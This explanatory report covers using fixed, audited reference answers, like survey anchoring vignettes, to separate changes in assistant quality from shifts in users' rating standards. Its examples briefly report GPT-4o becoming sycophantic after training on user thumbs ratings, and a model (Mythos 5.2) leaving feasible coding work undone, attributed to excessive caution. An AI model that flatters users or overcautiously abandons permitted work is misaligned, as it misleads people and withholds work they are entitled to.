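# Fixed reference answers for detecting shifts in how assistant users rate

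## Why can ratings alone not show whether the assistant or its users changed?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ask users to rate answers, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes with stars. They use these ratings to look for faults, compare versions of a model and train later ones. A rating depends on both the answer and the person judging it, so a change in ratings may come from either. One proposed way to find out which is to use fixed reference answers, which are saved answers that users rate again at intervals.

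If users press thumbs-up on 84% of an assistant's answers in both January and July, it may be that nothing changed, or the answers may have become worse while users came to expect less. If the July figure is instead 69%, the assistant may have declined, or it may have stayed the same while its users tried better products and began to want more.

Collecting more votes does not help, and a small model shows why. Give every answer a score for its quality as the user perceives it, and suppose that the scores form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The user presses thumbs-up when the score reaches a threshold r. Then

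share of thumbs-up = Φ((μ − r) / σ)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Only the gap between μ and r enters the formula. With invented figures and a σ of 10, six months could go as follows.

| What happened between January and July | Mean perceived quality, μ | Threshold, r | Thumbs-up in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 60 | 84% |
| Answers got worse, users expect less | 65 | 55 | 84% |
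| Answers got worse, users expect the same | 65 | 60 | 69% |
| Answers stayed the same, users expect more | 70 | 65 | 69% |

A million votes would measure the share to within a fraction of a percentage point but still leave μ and r unknown. A five-star scale has the same weakness. It has four thresholds instead of one, and if all four fall by the same amount as the quality of the answers, each star rating keeps its share of the votes. A user's rating standard is the set of thresholds that determines which rating they give to each level of perceived quality.

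### What can move a rating

The most direct cause of a shift in ratings is a change in the live answers, meaning those users receive from the assistant in ordinary use. These answers can change when a developer trains a new model, edits the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, or moves requests to different machines.

Prompts also change. As people learn what an assistant can do, they bring it longer or harder tasks, on which an unchanged model fails more often. In October 2025, OpenAI spent a week investigating complaints that Codex, its coding assistant, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault but several small ones, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that people were using Codex differently. Users were connecting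 it to more outside tools, and more sessions ran so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance drops as these summaries accumulate within a session. The checks the team listed covered hardware, software versions and prompts, but not whether users had become harder to please.

Average ratings can also change because different people are rating. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones, according to research on online reviews summarised in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The average can therefore fall even if neither the product nor any buyer's opinion changes. The ratings already posted also influence whether a person posts one.

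Even if the same people keep rating, each of them may change. A user's rating standard can rise or fall, and so can their scrutiny, meaning how closely they examine an answer and so how many of its flaws they notice. A programmer who used to skim the assistant's code and now runs it will find errors she would have missed before. Her standard hasn't changed, but the same answer now seems worse to her. In the formula above, a stricter standard raises r and closer scrutiny lowers μ, and the two can reduce the share of thumbs-up by the same amount. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call a person who becomes harder to satisfy in either way "pickier", but a developer might want to respond to the two changes differently.

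The rating form can also shift an average. DeJonge, Veenhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, examined forty years of Dutch surveys on happiness and life satisfaction. Two surveys sampled the same population in 2008, one offering four possible answers and the other five. After the researchers rescaled both sets of answers to a common range, average life satisfaction was 5.9 in one survey and 8.2 in the other. A developer who relabels the stars or moves the thumbs button could cause a similar jump, but would at least know the date of the change and could look for a break there.

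### Absolute and relative verdicts

When users give thumbs or stars, they make an absolute verdict, judging one answer against a standard they have in mind. When they make a relative verdict, they choose the better of two answers shown together. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, collects both kinds with one set of buttons. Visitors can prefer the left answer or the right one, declare a tie, or reject both as bad.

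Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe such a vote with three quantities, the perceived quality of each answer, q_a and q_b, and the voter's threshold r. The voter rejects both answers when the better of them falls short, that is, when max(q_a, q_b) < r. Otherwise the voter picks the one with the higher quality. The threshold plays no part in that choice, so a drift in what people expect should leave relative verdicts largely alone while it moves absolute ones. (Their own analysis of Arena votes found people growing harsher towards models that had not changed.)

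Relative verdicts can't fully replace absolute ones, because a person using an assistant at work normally receives one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A relative verdict also doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to use, which is often what the developer needs to know.

### When the assistant did change

Complaints that an assistant has "got dumber" are sometimes correct. The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. These models, now long out of date, were then behind ChatGPT. One task had 1,000 questions on whether a number is prime, half of them about primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its working, although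 the prompt asked for it, and it classed nearly every number as not prime, which was correct for about half the questions.

Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of its opinions changed, far more than chance variation would produce. When the researchers put a set of opinion questions twice to the same version, its answers differed on 2.8% of them for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

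It is less clear from programming problems than from prime numbers whether GPT-4 had become worse. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the testing site could not run code with those marks. Once they were removed, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. A person reading the answers in a chat window, where such marks typically produce a neat code box, might have rated the June version higher, while someone feeding the output straight into another program would have found it broken. So even a documented change in the answers is not enough to predict whether the average rating will rise or fall.

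Services still change even when their names stay the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even developers can have trouble seeing such changes in the feedback they receive. In August 2025, users began to report that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs. One, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how the servers shared their load. Of the other two, both from late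 August, one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model skip the most probable next word.

Anthropic wrote that the first reports were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", and its own evaluations missed the problem. This is plausible because, even if each misrouted answer lost two stars out of five, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average by only 0.016 stars, which nobody would notice. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by about a third of a star. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual.

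Much the same happened the following spring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on complaints about Claude's performance on April 14. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reports of worse answers to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen.
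- From March 26 a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of any session that had once sat idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which cost 3% on one evaluation.

Developers who used the same models directly through the programming interface were unaffected. So even a frozen (unchanging) model can give different live answers when the software around it changes. The complaints again looked like ordinary variation at first, and neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced the faults.

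Both accounts come from the company whose product was at fault. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so the accounts are good evidence that the faults existed, but weaker evidence that they explain all of the complaints, because nobody measured what users expected before or after.

Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that more than 1,200 readers of the technology magazine Android Authority voted in a November 2026 poll on Google's Gemini, and over 60% said it had got worse in recent months. The voters selected themselves. Gemini can choose a model automatically according to the difficulty of the task, and paying users who reach certain limits may continue on a lighter model, so the answers may have got worse for some of them. Paying users may also have come to expect more for their money. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

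In the other case, Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage users' work. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, company representative Edwin Arbus suggested that complaints about unfinished tasks might stem from excessive caution in the model. In the company's tests, a recent model, Mythos 5.2, left feasible programming work undone in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Arbus also admitted that for two days in June 2026 the company had restricted some answers without telling the affected users, which involved about 0.03% of traffic. The answers did change, but it is unclear whether those changes caused the complaints. Arbus asked users to send their session identifiers so that the company could find out.

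### Why the direction matters

Misreading an average rating matters more because ratings are used to train models as well as to evaluate them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. User ratings can be one of those signals.

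If users' standards fall, answers that would once have earned a thumbs-down now earn a thumbs-up, and ratings no longer separate them from good answers. A model that gives weaker answers then scores as well as its predecessor, and training does less to discourage those answers. The developer sees a steady or rising average rating and has no reason to step in.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had gone well and the standard evaluations had looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, then began to withdraw it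 within days. Its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. There is no evidence that users' standards fell during those few days, and the update probably appealed to a liking for agreement that they already had. Still, the case shows that a model can please its raters while its answers get worse, and that a developer who relies on their approval can miss the decline.

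When users' standards rise, a stable system appears to decline, so the developer may withdraw a sound release or send engineers to look for a fault that does not exist. Outsiders may conclude that progress has stalled. The training data also become inconsistent because, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out, labels from different periods encode different standards. If a developer pools two years of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels, two answers of equal quality can carry opposite labels because users judged one early and the other late. A model trained on the pool might learn to associate quality with whatever else differed between the years, such as the topics people asked about.

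Under the proposed method, auditors first check the quality of a small set of saved prompts and answers. The same users then rate these reference answers at regular intervals, on the same scale as their live answers. Because the reference answers stay fixed, they cannot be the cause of any change in their ratings. The developer can use the size of that change to estimate how far users' standards or scrutiny have shifted, and compare it with the change in live ratings. Survey researchers use a similar device called an anchoring vignette, a short fixed description that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. However, no published study appears to have asked ordinary users of an assistant to rate fixed, audited answers repeatedly.

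## How do anchoring vignettes work in survey research?

Survey researchers designed anchoring vignettes to compare different people, usually at a single point in time. Two people in the same state of health may rate it differently, one as "fair" and the other as "good", because they use the questionnaire's scale differently. The survey then shows a difference in health that does not exist.

The problem can reverse a ranking. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, yet they report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, people report very little. Americans report the same illnesses at even higher rates than Keralites do. Anyone who relied on these reports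 would conclude that Bihar is the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

Researchers had long tried to make everyone use a scale in the same way by writing more concrete questions or labelling the scale's ends, with uneven success. Another approach, the self-anchoring scale, asked people to think of the most extreme examples they knew, such as their most liberal and most conservative friends, and to place themselves between the two. But people know different extremes, so the ends of the scale still differ from person to person.

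King and colleagues measured differences in how people use a scale and then corrected for them. Political scientists had done something similar with election candidates since the 1970s. A candidate's position is the same whoever judges it, so if two voters place the candidate at different points, they are probably using the scale differently. But candidates often try to seem to agree with everyone, which makes them unreliable reference points. With short descriptions of imaginary people, researchers can control what every respondent sees.

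### What respondents rate

One set of vignettes concerns political efficacy, which here means how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five characters all lack clean drinking water, and the researchers listed them from most to least say:

- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win.
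- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties before an election.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro knows of local leaders who could help, but they have put industrial development first.
- Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and "suffers in silence".

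Respondents rate how much say they have themselves, and then how much each character has, using the same five answers: no say at all, little say, some say, a lot of say, or unlimited say. Moses's situation is the same in every interview. If one group of respondents gives him "some say" and another gives him "no say at all", and both understand his situation alike, they must be applying different standards. Survey researchers call this difference "differential item functioning", a term from educational testing.

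### China and Mexico

King and colleagues put these questions to 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico. The interviews, completed in June 2002, were trial runs for larger surveys by the World Health Organization. Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party in an election that observers widely accepted as free and fair. Nothing comparable had happened in China, so the researchers expected Mexicans to report more say in government.

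In a standard statistical model of the raw answers that allowed for age, sex and education, Chinese respondents came out 0.67 units above Mexican respondents. The unit is the standard deviation of the random error in how people perceive their own level. After the researchers used the vignettes to correct for rating standards, Chinese respondents came out 0.36 units below. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.09, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

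The ratings of Moses help explain the reversal. About 40% of the Chinese respondents gave themselves less say than they gave him, although he can't vote and has given up. They rated their own say fairly high, but rated people with very little influence even higher.

The demonstration is striking, but it would be more convincing if the correction could have been checked against an independent measure of political efficacy. No such measure existed, so the case for the correction rests on what the researchers already knew about the two countries. The sample also covered only a few provinces.

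### Recoding a self-rating by its place among the vignettes

The simpler of the two corrections replaces each person's self-rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. This requires no statistical model. The recoded variable is called C.

Suppose that a survey uses only Moses and Alison, with Moses at the lower level. C can then take five values:

- 1 if the self-rating is below the rating of Moses
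- 2 if it equals the rating of Moses
- 3 if it lies between the two ratings
- 4 if it equals the rating of Alison
- 5 if it is above the rating of Alison

With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 possible values, so five vignettes give eleven. The table uses invented answers from two respondents, Ruth and Daniel, on a scale from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). The last two rows show the results if Daniel had answered differently.

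| Respondent | Self-rating | Rating of Moses | Rating of Alison | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Daniel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Daniel, if he rates both characters alike | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Daniel, if he puts Moses above Alison | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

Ruth rates herself higher than Daniel rates himself. But she rates herself below Alison, while he rates himself equal to Alison, so the recoding ranks Daniel above Ruth. The method uses only the order of each person's answers, so nobody has to decide what "some say" means.

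In the third row, Daniel gives himself, Moses and Alison the same rating. Matching Moses would make C 2 and matching Alison would make it 4, so C becomes the range from 2 to 4. In the last row, he puts the characters in the wrong order. He rates himself below Moses, which implies a C of 1, and above Alison, which implies a C of 5. The range then covers every possible value and gives no information about his position.

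Some ties and reversals still give a single value of C. If Daniel gave both characters a 2 and himself a 3, he would be above both and C would be 5. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) lists all thirteen patterns that a self-rating and two vignette ratings can form. Nine give a single value of C and four give a range.

To show how C is distributed across a population, an analyst must decide what to do with people whose C is a range. Leaving them out is simplest, but this distorts the result if they differ from everyone else. King and colleagues divided each of these people equally among their possible values, so a range from 2 to 4 added a third of a person to each of 2, 3 and 4. This is easy to do, but it flattens the distribution when many people have ranges.

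King and Wand developed a method that uses information about the respondent, such as age or education. A statistical model estimates how likely each value of C is for someone with those characteristics, and the analyst then rescales the probabilities within the range so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives people like Daniel a 30% chance of a C of 2, 15% of 3 and 5% of 4. These add up to 50%, so the rescaled chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The result depends on how well the model predicts C from those characteristics.

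The choice of method can matter a good deal. In *anchors*, a manual for software that makes these corrections, Wand, King and Lau analyse a survey of 3,500 people about freedom to criticise the government. Its six vignettes run from Kay, who often criticises official decisions in newspapers, to Sonny, who never mentions the government even at home. The most common response, from 233 people, was to give all six characters the same rating. Only 773 people used more than one rating and never contradicted the intended order.

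The assumed order caused part of the trouble. The researchers had meant Kay to be freer than Michael, who disagrees with the government and says so to anyone. But 32% of respondents rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer, and the rest rated them equally. After the analysts reversed this pair and one other, the number of people who never contradicted the order rose to 1,246, still well under half the sample. Wand and colleagues then compared East Asia with Oceania using four ways of handling the ranges: the three above and a worst case that bunches people on as few values as possible. The four charts looked quite different. When many people have ranges, a report of corrected results therefore needs to explain how the analyst handled those ranges.

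### A model of the thresholds

The second correction uses a statistical model that treats some ties and reversals as random error, so it loses less information than the recoding. Researchers also don't have to show the vignettes to everyone. The model has the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| μ_i | Actual level of respondent i, for example how much say she really has | The respondent |
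| θ_j | Actual level of the character in vignette j | The vignette only |
| τ_ik | Threshold between answer k and the next answer up | The respondent and the answer |
| σ | Size of the random error in how people perceive a vignette | Nothing, in the basic version |

Respondent i perceives their own level as μ_i plus a random error with standard deviation 1, and character j's level as θ_j plus a random error with standard deviation σ. In both cases, the respondent gives answer k when the perceived level falls between thresholds τ_i(k−1) and τ_ik. These thresholds are the respondent's rating standard.

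The chance that respondent i gives herself answer k or lower is

Φ(τ_ik − μ_i)

where Φ is the same bell-curve proportion as in the thumbs-up formula. Here too only the gap between level and threshold counts, so self-ratings alone can't separate a higher level from a stricter standard.

The chance that she gives the character in vignette j answer k or lower is

Φ((τ_ik − θ_j) / σ)

Here θ_j has no subscript i because the character's level is the same for everyone. In the model, when two groups rate the same character differently, the difference comes from their thresholds.

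Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 69% of people say they have at least "some say". On the bell curve, this means that each group's average level is half a unit above its threshold for "some say". Now suppose that σ is 1 and that 84% of group A but only 50% of group B say that Jane has at least "some say". Jane is then one unit above group A's threshold and exactly at group B's. Since Jane's level is fixed, group B's threshold must be one unit higher. Each group's average is half a unit above its own threshold, so group B's actual average level must also be one unit higher than group A's, although their self-ratings are identical.

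If ratings had no random error and could take any value, two vignettes would be enough to place a single person. Each person could start the scale at a different point and stretch it by a different amount, which makes two unknowns. Setting the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1 gives

actual level = (self-rating − lower vignette rating) / (higher vignette rating − lower vignette rating)

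For Ruth this is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67, and for Daniel it is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1), or 1. Daniel has more say by this measure, as he does in the recoding.

Real surveys ask each person too few questions to estimate individual thresholds, so the model predicts the thresholds from characteristics such as country, age, sex and education. The lowest threshold is a weighted sum of these characteristics. Each higher threshold equals the one below it plus the exponential of another weighted sum, which is always positive and so keeps the thresholds in order. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same predicted thresholds, even if one of them is much harder to impress.

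In the political survey, all four thresholds were lower in China than in Mexico. The lowest, between "no say at all" and "little say", was 1.06 units lower. The estimated levels of the five characters followed the intended order, from 1.28 for Alison to 0.62 for Moses, although the model did not impose that order.

King and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 simulated datasets. In each, they set both the actual level and the thresholds one unit higher for people in one country. The standard model found no difference between the countries, while the vignette model's estimates averaged almost exactly one unit. Because the researchers generated the data from their own model, the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real respondents.

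### How many vignettes, and for whom?

One vignette is enough in principle for the threshold model. King and colleagues usually used five to seven, but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. A vignette helps most when some people rate themselves above the character and others below. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a question-and-answer guide to the method, gives a deliberately useless example that asks how mobile someone is if they can run 500 miles in a day. Nearly everyone would choose the top answer, so researchers couldn't use the ratings to learn where people place their other thresholds.

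The model can also reduce the cost of a survey. Researchers can write four vignettes and show each to a quarter of the respondents, which adds only one question to the average interview. In a survey that returns to the same people, they can include the vignettes in only some rounds. Both methods require the survey to record characteristics that predict people's standards. If it doesn't, the guide recommends showing the vignettes to everyone and recoding each person's answers.

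### The two assumptions

Both corrections depend on two assumptions. Wand (2013), in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, points out that vignettes remove the need to assume that everyone understands the scale the same way, but require new assumptions.

Response consistency is the assumption that each person uses a question's answer categories in the same way when rating herself as when rating the vignette characters. Different people may still use the categories differently. A man who dislikes complaining violates the assumption if he calls his own backache "mild" and a vignette character's equally bad backache "severe". His vignette ratings reflect the standard he applies to other people, which is the wrong one for correcting his self-rating.

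Vignette equivalence is the assumption that all respondents perceive the level described in a vignette in the same way and on the same single scale, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a violation while testing health questions, when they considered describing someone who can run 20 kilometres. With some wordings and translations, people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and they would have rated the runner less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres. Their ratings would have reflected a different view of the runner rather than a different standard for good health.

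When response consistency fails, the correction can still reduce the error in a self-rating, but it can also increase it. If a person's actual level is A and her self-rating is distorted by s, her self-rating is A + s. Subtracting v, the distortion in her vignette ratings, leaves A + (s − v). The correction is perfect if s and v are equal, and it still helps if s − v is closer to zero than s is. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that it will normally help, since the same person with the same habits gives both answers. That is plausible but not guaranteed. With s at 0.2 and v at 0.8, the correction would turn an error of 0.2 into one of −0.6.

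Failures of the two assumptions would affect the result from China differently. Some respondents may have exaggerated their own influence because they were wary of criticising the government to an interviewer, while rating the characters honestly. This would violate response consistency, but it would make the Chinese respondents look more influential after correction, so it can't explain why they came out lower. A failure of vignette equivalence could explain it. If many Chinese respondents imagined that Moses could get help through personal connections, they would have rated him above themselves for a reason unrelated to their standards. The order of the estimated vignette levels is somewhat reassuring, but it would be the same if Chinese respondents saw every character as having somewhat more say than Mexican respondents did.

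Researchers have since tested both assumptions directly, with mixed results. The original work included one check against a physical measurement. King and colleagues used surveys that asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across a road. A random half of the respondents also rated vignettes about eyesight, and a random half took an eye-chart test.

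The eye test result was the distance at which a person with normal vision would see as well as the respondent did at six metres, so larger numbers meant worse sight. The average was 8.0 metres in Slovakia and 10.8 in China. The self-ratings differed by only 0.01 units, with a standard error of 0.05. After the vignette correction, the gap was 0.46 units, with worse sight in China, as on the eye chart. *Anchoring Vignettes* says the raw answers ranked the countries the wrong way round, but the published figures show a tie. Because the corrected ratings and the eye chart use different units, the comparison supports the direction of the correction but can't confirm its size.

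### Wording and order

How plausible the assumptions are depends largely on how the vignettes are written. They should describe the relevant level in concrete terms and otherwise encourage respondents to think of someone like themselves, so researchers often match the character's name to the respondent's sex and culture. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises against asking respondents to imagine themselves in the situation. In many cultures, people answered superstitiously or too optimistically when asked to imagine their own misfortunes, and their answers tended to be less stable when researchers repeated the question.

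The guide also recommends presenting vignettes in random order. When they run from best to worst, people may simply assign one to each answer category, which they can't do with a single question about themselves.

Early advice was to ask for the self-rating before the vignettes, in case the descriptions influenced it. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested changes to the method in randomised experiments, using a national telephone survey and a separate online survey. They came to favour putting the vignettes first, reasoning that this influence can be useful because the descriptions show respondents what the question means. Someone who has just read about petitions and elections is more likely to understand "say in government" as the researchers intended.

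However, such a self-rating may no longer be comparable with one from a survey without vignettes. Changing the order halfway through a survey could cause a jump in its results, as changing the answer options did in the Dutch happiness surveys. The order may matter less in repeated surveys, because respondents may remember the vignettes from earlier rounds.

The experiments also tested a shortcut in which respondents compared themselves with a character instead of rating both separately. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports that the answers were less consistent and less informative. King and colleagues had earlier asked people to pick the character closest to themselves. They found that this worked less well than separate ratings, partly because people struggled to keep all the descriptions in mind at once.

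### Comparing the same people over time

Repeated interviews can remove some differences in how people use a rating scale without vignettes. If a woman always describes moderate pain as "severe", her habit cancels out when a researcher subtracts last year's rating from this year's. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, the change in her ratings reveals nothing about her absolute level of pain, or about the effects of characteristics that stay the same, such as her sex. The method also works only if her standard has stayed the same. If she now calls the same pain "moderate", the researcher will see an improvement that did not happen.

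The same vignettes might not suit every year of a long survey. King and colleagues suggest that, for measures such as price indices, each fixed point only needs to cover a few years, as long as it overlaps with the next. Analysts could then compare distant years through a chain of shorter comparisons. With vignettes, respondents in at least one round would have to rate both the old descriptions and the new ones, and any error at one link would carry over into every later comparison.

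## How do fixed reference answers separate a moved standard from changed answers?

Survey researchers use the threshold model to compare people, but it also works for comparing dates. Ratings of live answers replace self-ratings, and reference answers replace vignettes. January's raters and July's raters correspond to two groups of respondents, even when they are the same people.

The formulas are the same, with date t in place of respondent i. At date t, live answers have an average perceived quality μ_t and users have thresholds τ_kt. The quality of reference answer j, θ_j, has no subscript t because the answer doesn't change, so only a change in the thresholds can change how users rate it.

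The table below uses the invented figures from the start of the report, where a user's threshold for a thumbs-up in January was 60 and 84% of live answers got one. It adds one reference answer with a perceived quality of 65 and the same spread of 10. In January, 69% of users give this answer a thumbs-up.

| What happened between January and July | Threshold in July | Live answers, thumbs-up in July | Reference answer, thumbs-up in July |
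|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 84% | 69% |
| Answers got worse, users expect less | 55 | 84% | 84% |
| Answers got worse, users expect the same | 60 | 69% | 69% |
| Answers stayed the same, users expect more | 65 | 69% | 50% |

Live ratings alone gave two pairs of identical results, but no two rows match once the reference ratings are added. In the second row, the fixed reference answer was half a unit above the threshold and is now a full unit above it. One unit is 10 points, so the threshold has fallen by 5 points. Live answers are still one unit above the threshold, so their quality must also have fallen by 5 points.

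This calculation assumes that live and reference ratings have the same spread. Live ratings probably have a larger spread because the answers themselves differ, but how much larger can't be measured from thumbs ratings. With star ratings, the reference ratings locate the four thresholds between the five star levels, and the share of live answers above each threshold shows how widely their quality varies.

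Peracchi and Rossetti (2013), in *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, work out how much information such data contain. Their simplest case has three possible ratings and one characteristic that may affect them, which can be the date. The model for live ratings then has seven unknowns: the average level, its change, the spread, two thresholds and the change in each threshold. Choosing a zero and a unit for the scale leaves five. The data supply only four independent numbers, the shares of two of the three ratings at each date, which are too few to determine the five unknowns.

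A reference answer supplies four more numbers. If response consistency and vignette equivalence hold, it adds only two unknowns, its own quality and spread. That makes eight numbers for seven unknowns, so the extra number provides a check. If the reference ratings show that the gap between the two thresholds has widened by a tenth, the live ratings should show the same. A clear mismatch would mean that some assumption is wrong, but it wouldn't show which one. Every further reference answer adds two more checks.

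### Subtracting one change from the other

A rougher calculation uses average ratings. Suppose that each average is the sum of the perceived quality of the answers and the users' leniency at that date. Leniency affects live and reference answers equally, while the quality of the reference answers stays the same. Any change in the reference average is then a change in leniency, which gives

change in perceived live quality = (L₂ − L₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

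where L is the average live rating, R is the average reference rating, and 1 and 2 are the two dates. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. They typically use it to compare a region that changed a law with one that did not, and they have to assume that the two would otherwise have followed the same course. The formula for ratings needs four assumptions:

- Users apply the same standard to live and reference answers at each date, or at least standards that differ by a constant amount.
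- They perceive the reference answers at the same quality in every round.
- The same people, or equivalent groups, rate both kinds of answer on the same form at both dates.
- Leniency changes by the same amount for poor, middling and good answers.

The first assumption is weaker than the survey version of response consistency. If users always rate saved answers half a star more generously than answers they need for their work, the half star cancels out. The difference causes an error only if it changes between rounds.

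The result of the subtraction is a change in perceived live quality, which may have causes other than the model. People may have started to bring harder tasks, as some Codex users did, and received worse answers from the same system. The subtraction rules out a change in the users' standard, but the developer still has to find out why the answers got worse.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried a similar subtraction on votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of eighteen frozen models, they estimated how "both are bad" votes changed from month to month on pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those changes from the votes on pairs that did. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Since the models had not changed, a perfect correction would have left about zero, so this one worked well. But the models were still answering new prompts,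 and the researchers suggest that fixed prompts and answers, which they did not test, would be a stricter reference. They also recommend publishing the uncorrected measure beside the corrected one, because users whose needs have grown really are less satisfied.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel of users rates the same three reference answers, of low, middle and high quality, in each of two months. The figures are invented, and the panel is large enough that chance has little effect on the ratings.

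| Average stars | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live answers | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Low reference | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Middle reference | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| High reference | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |

Ratings of the live answers are flat, but users now rate all three reference answers more generously. If the live answers had kept their quality, their ratings should have risen too.

The size of the decline depends on which reference answer the developer subtracts. The high one implies a fall of 0.2 stars and the middle one a fall of 0.5. Since the live average lies between these two, it makes sense to use both, with the formula that places a self-rating between two vignettes:

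January: (3.9 − 3.0) / (4.2 − 3.0) = 0.75

July: (3.9 − 3.5) / (4.4 − 3.5) = 0.44

The live average has fallen from 75% to 44% of the way between the middle and high references. By January's standard, July's live answers would get about 3.5 stars, a decline of 0.37. If the live average had stayed at 75%, July's more generous users would have given the answers almost 4.2 stars.

Averaging the three reference changes also gives 0.37, but this is a coincidence. If the low reference had stayed at 2.0, the average would have been 0.23, but the position of the live answers between the other two references would have been the same.

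### Why one reference answer is not enough

Users can change how they use a scale in several ways that look the same on a single item. In each row below, the middle reference answer's rating rises from 3.0 to 3.4. The figures are again invented.

| What changed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| January ratings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Shift: users add 0.4 stars to everything | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
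| Stretch: every rating moves 20% further from one star | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling: users are more lenient, but many already gave the high reference five stars | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

If the live answers are about as good as the high reference, the developer should subtract 0.4 stars after the shift, 0.6 after the stretch and 0.2 in the ceiling case. With only the middle reference, they would subtract 0.4 in all three cases.

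The ceiling is a limit of the scale rather than a change in what users think. If six users in ten already give an answer five stars and the rest give it four, its average is 4.6. Even if all ten become a full star more generous, the average can rise by only 0.4. A ceiling also hides real improvements in live answers, and reference answers can't reveal them. In the worked example, the high reference moved least, which could be due to a ceiling. The developer could check how many users had already given it five stars in January.

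In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues measured shifts and stretches in scale use between people. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate their own well-being on a slider from 0 to 100, along with items meant to have the same true level for everyone. Some items were short descriptions of a person's situation, and others were pictures, such as a grey circle whose darkness respondents rated. The items came in sets of three, at low, medium and high levels. None was extreme, so few people would need the ends of the slider.

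Their model, without its error terms, is

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (average person's rating − 60)

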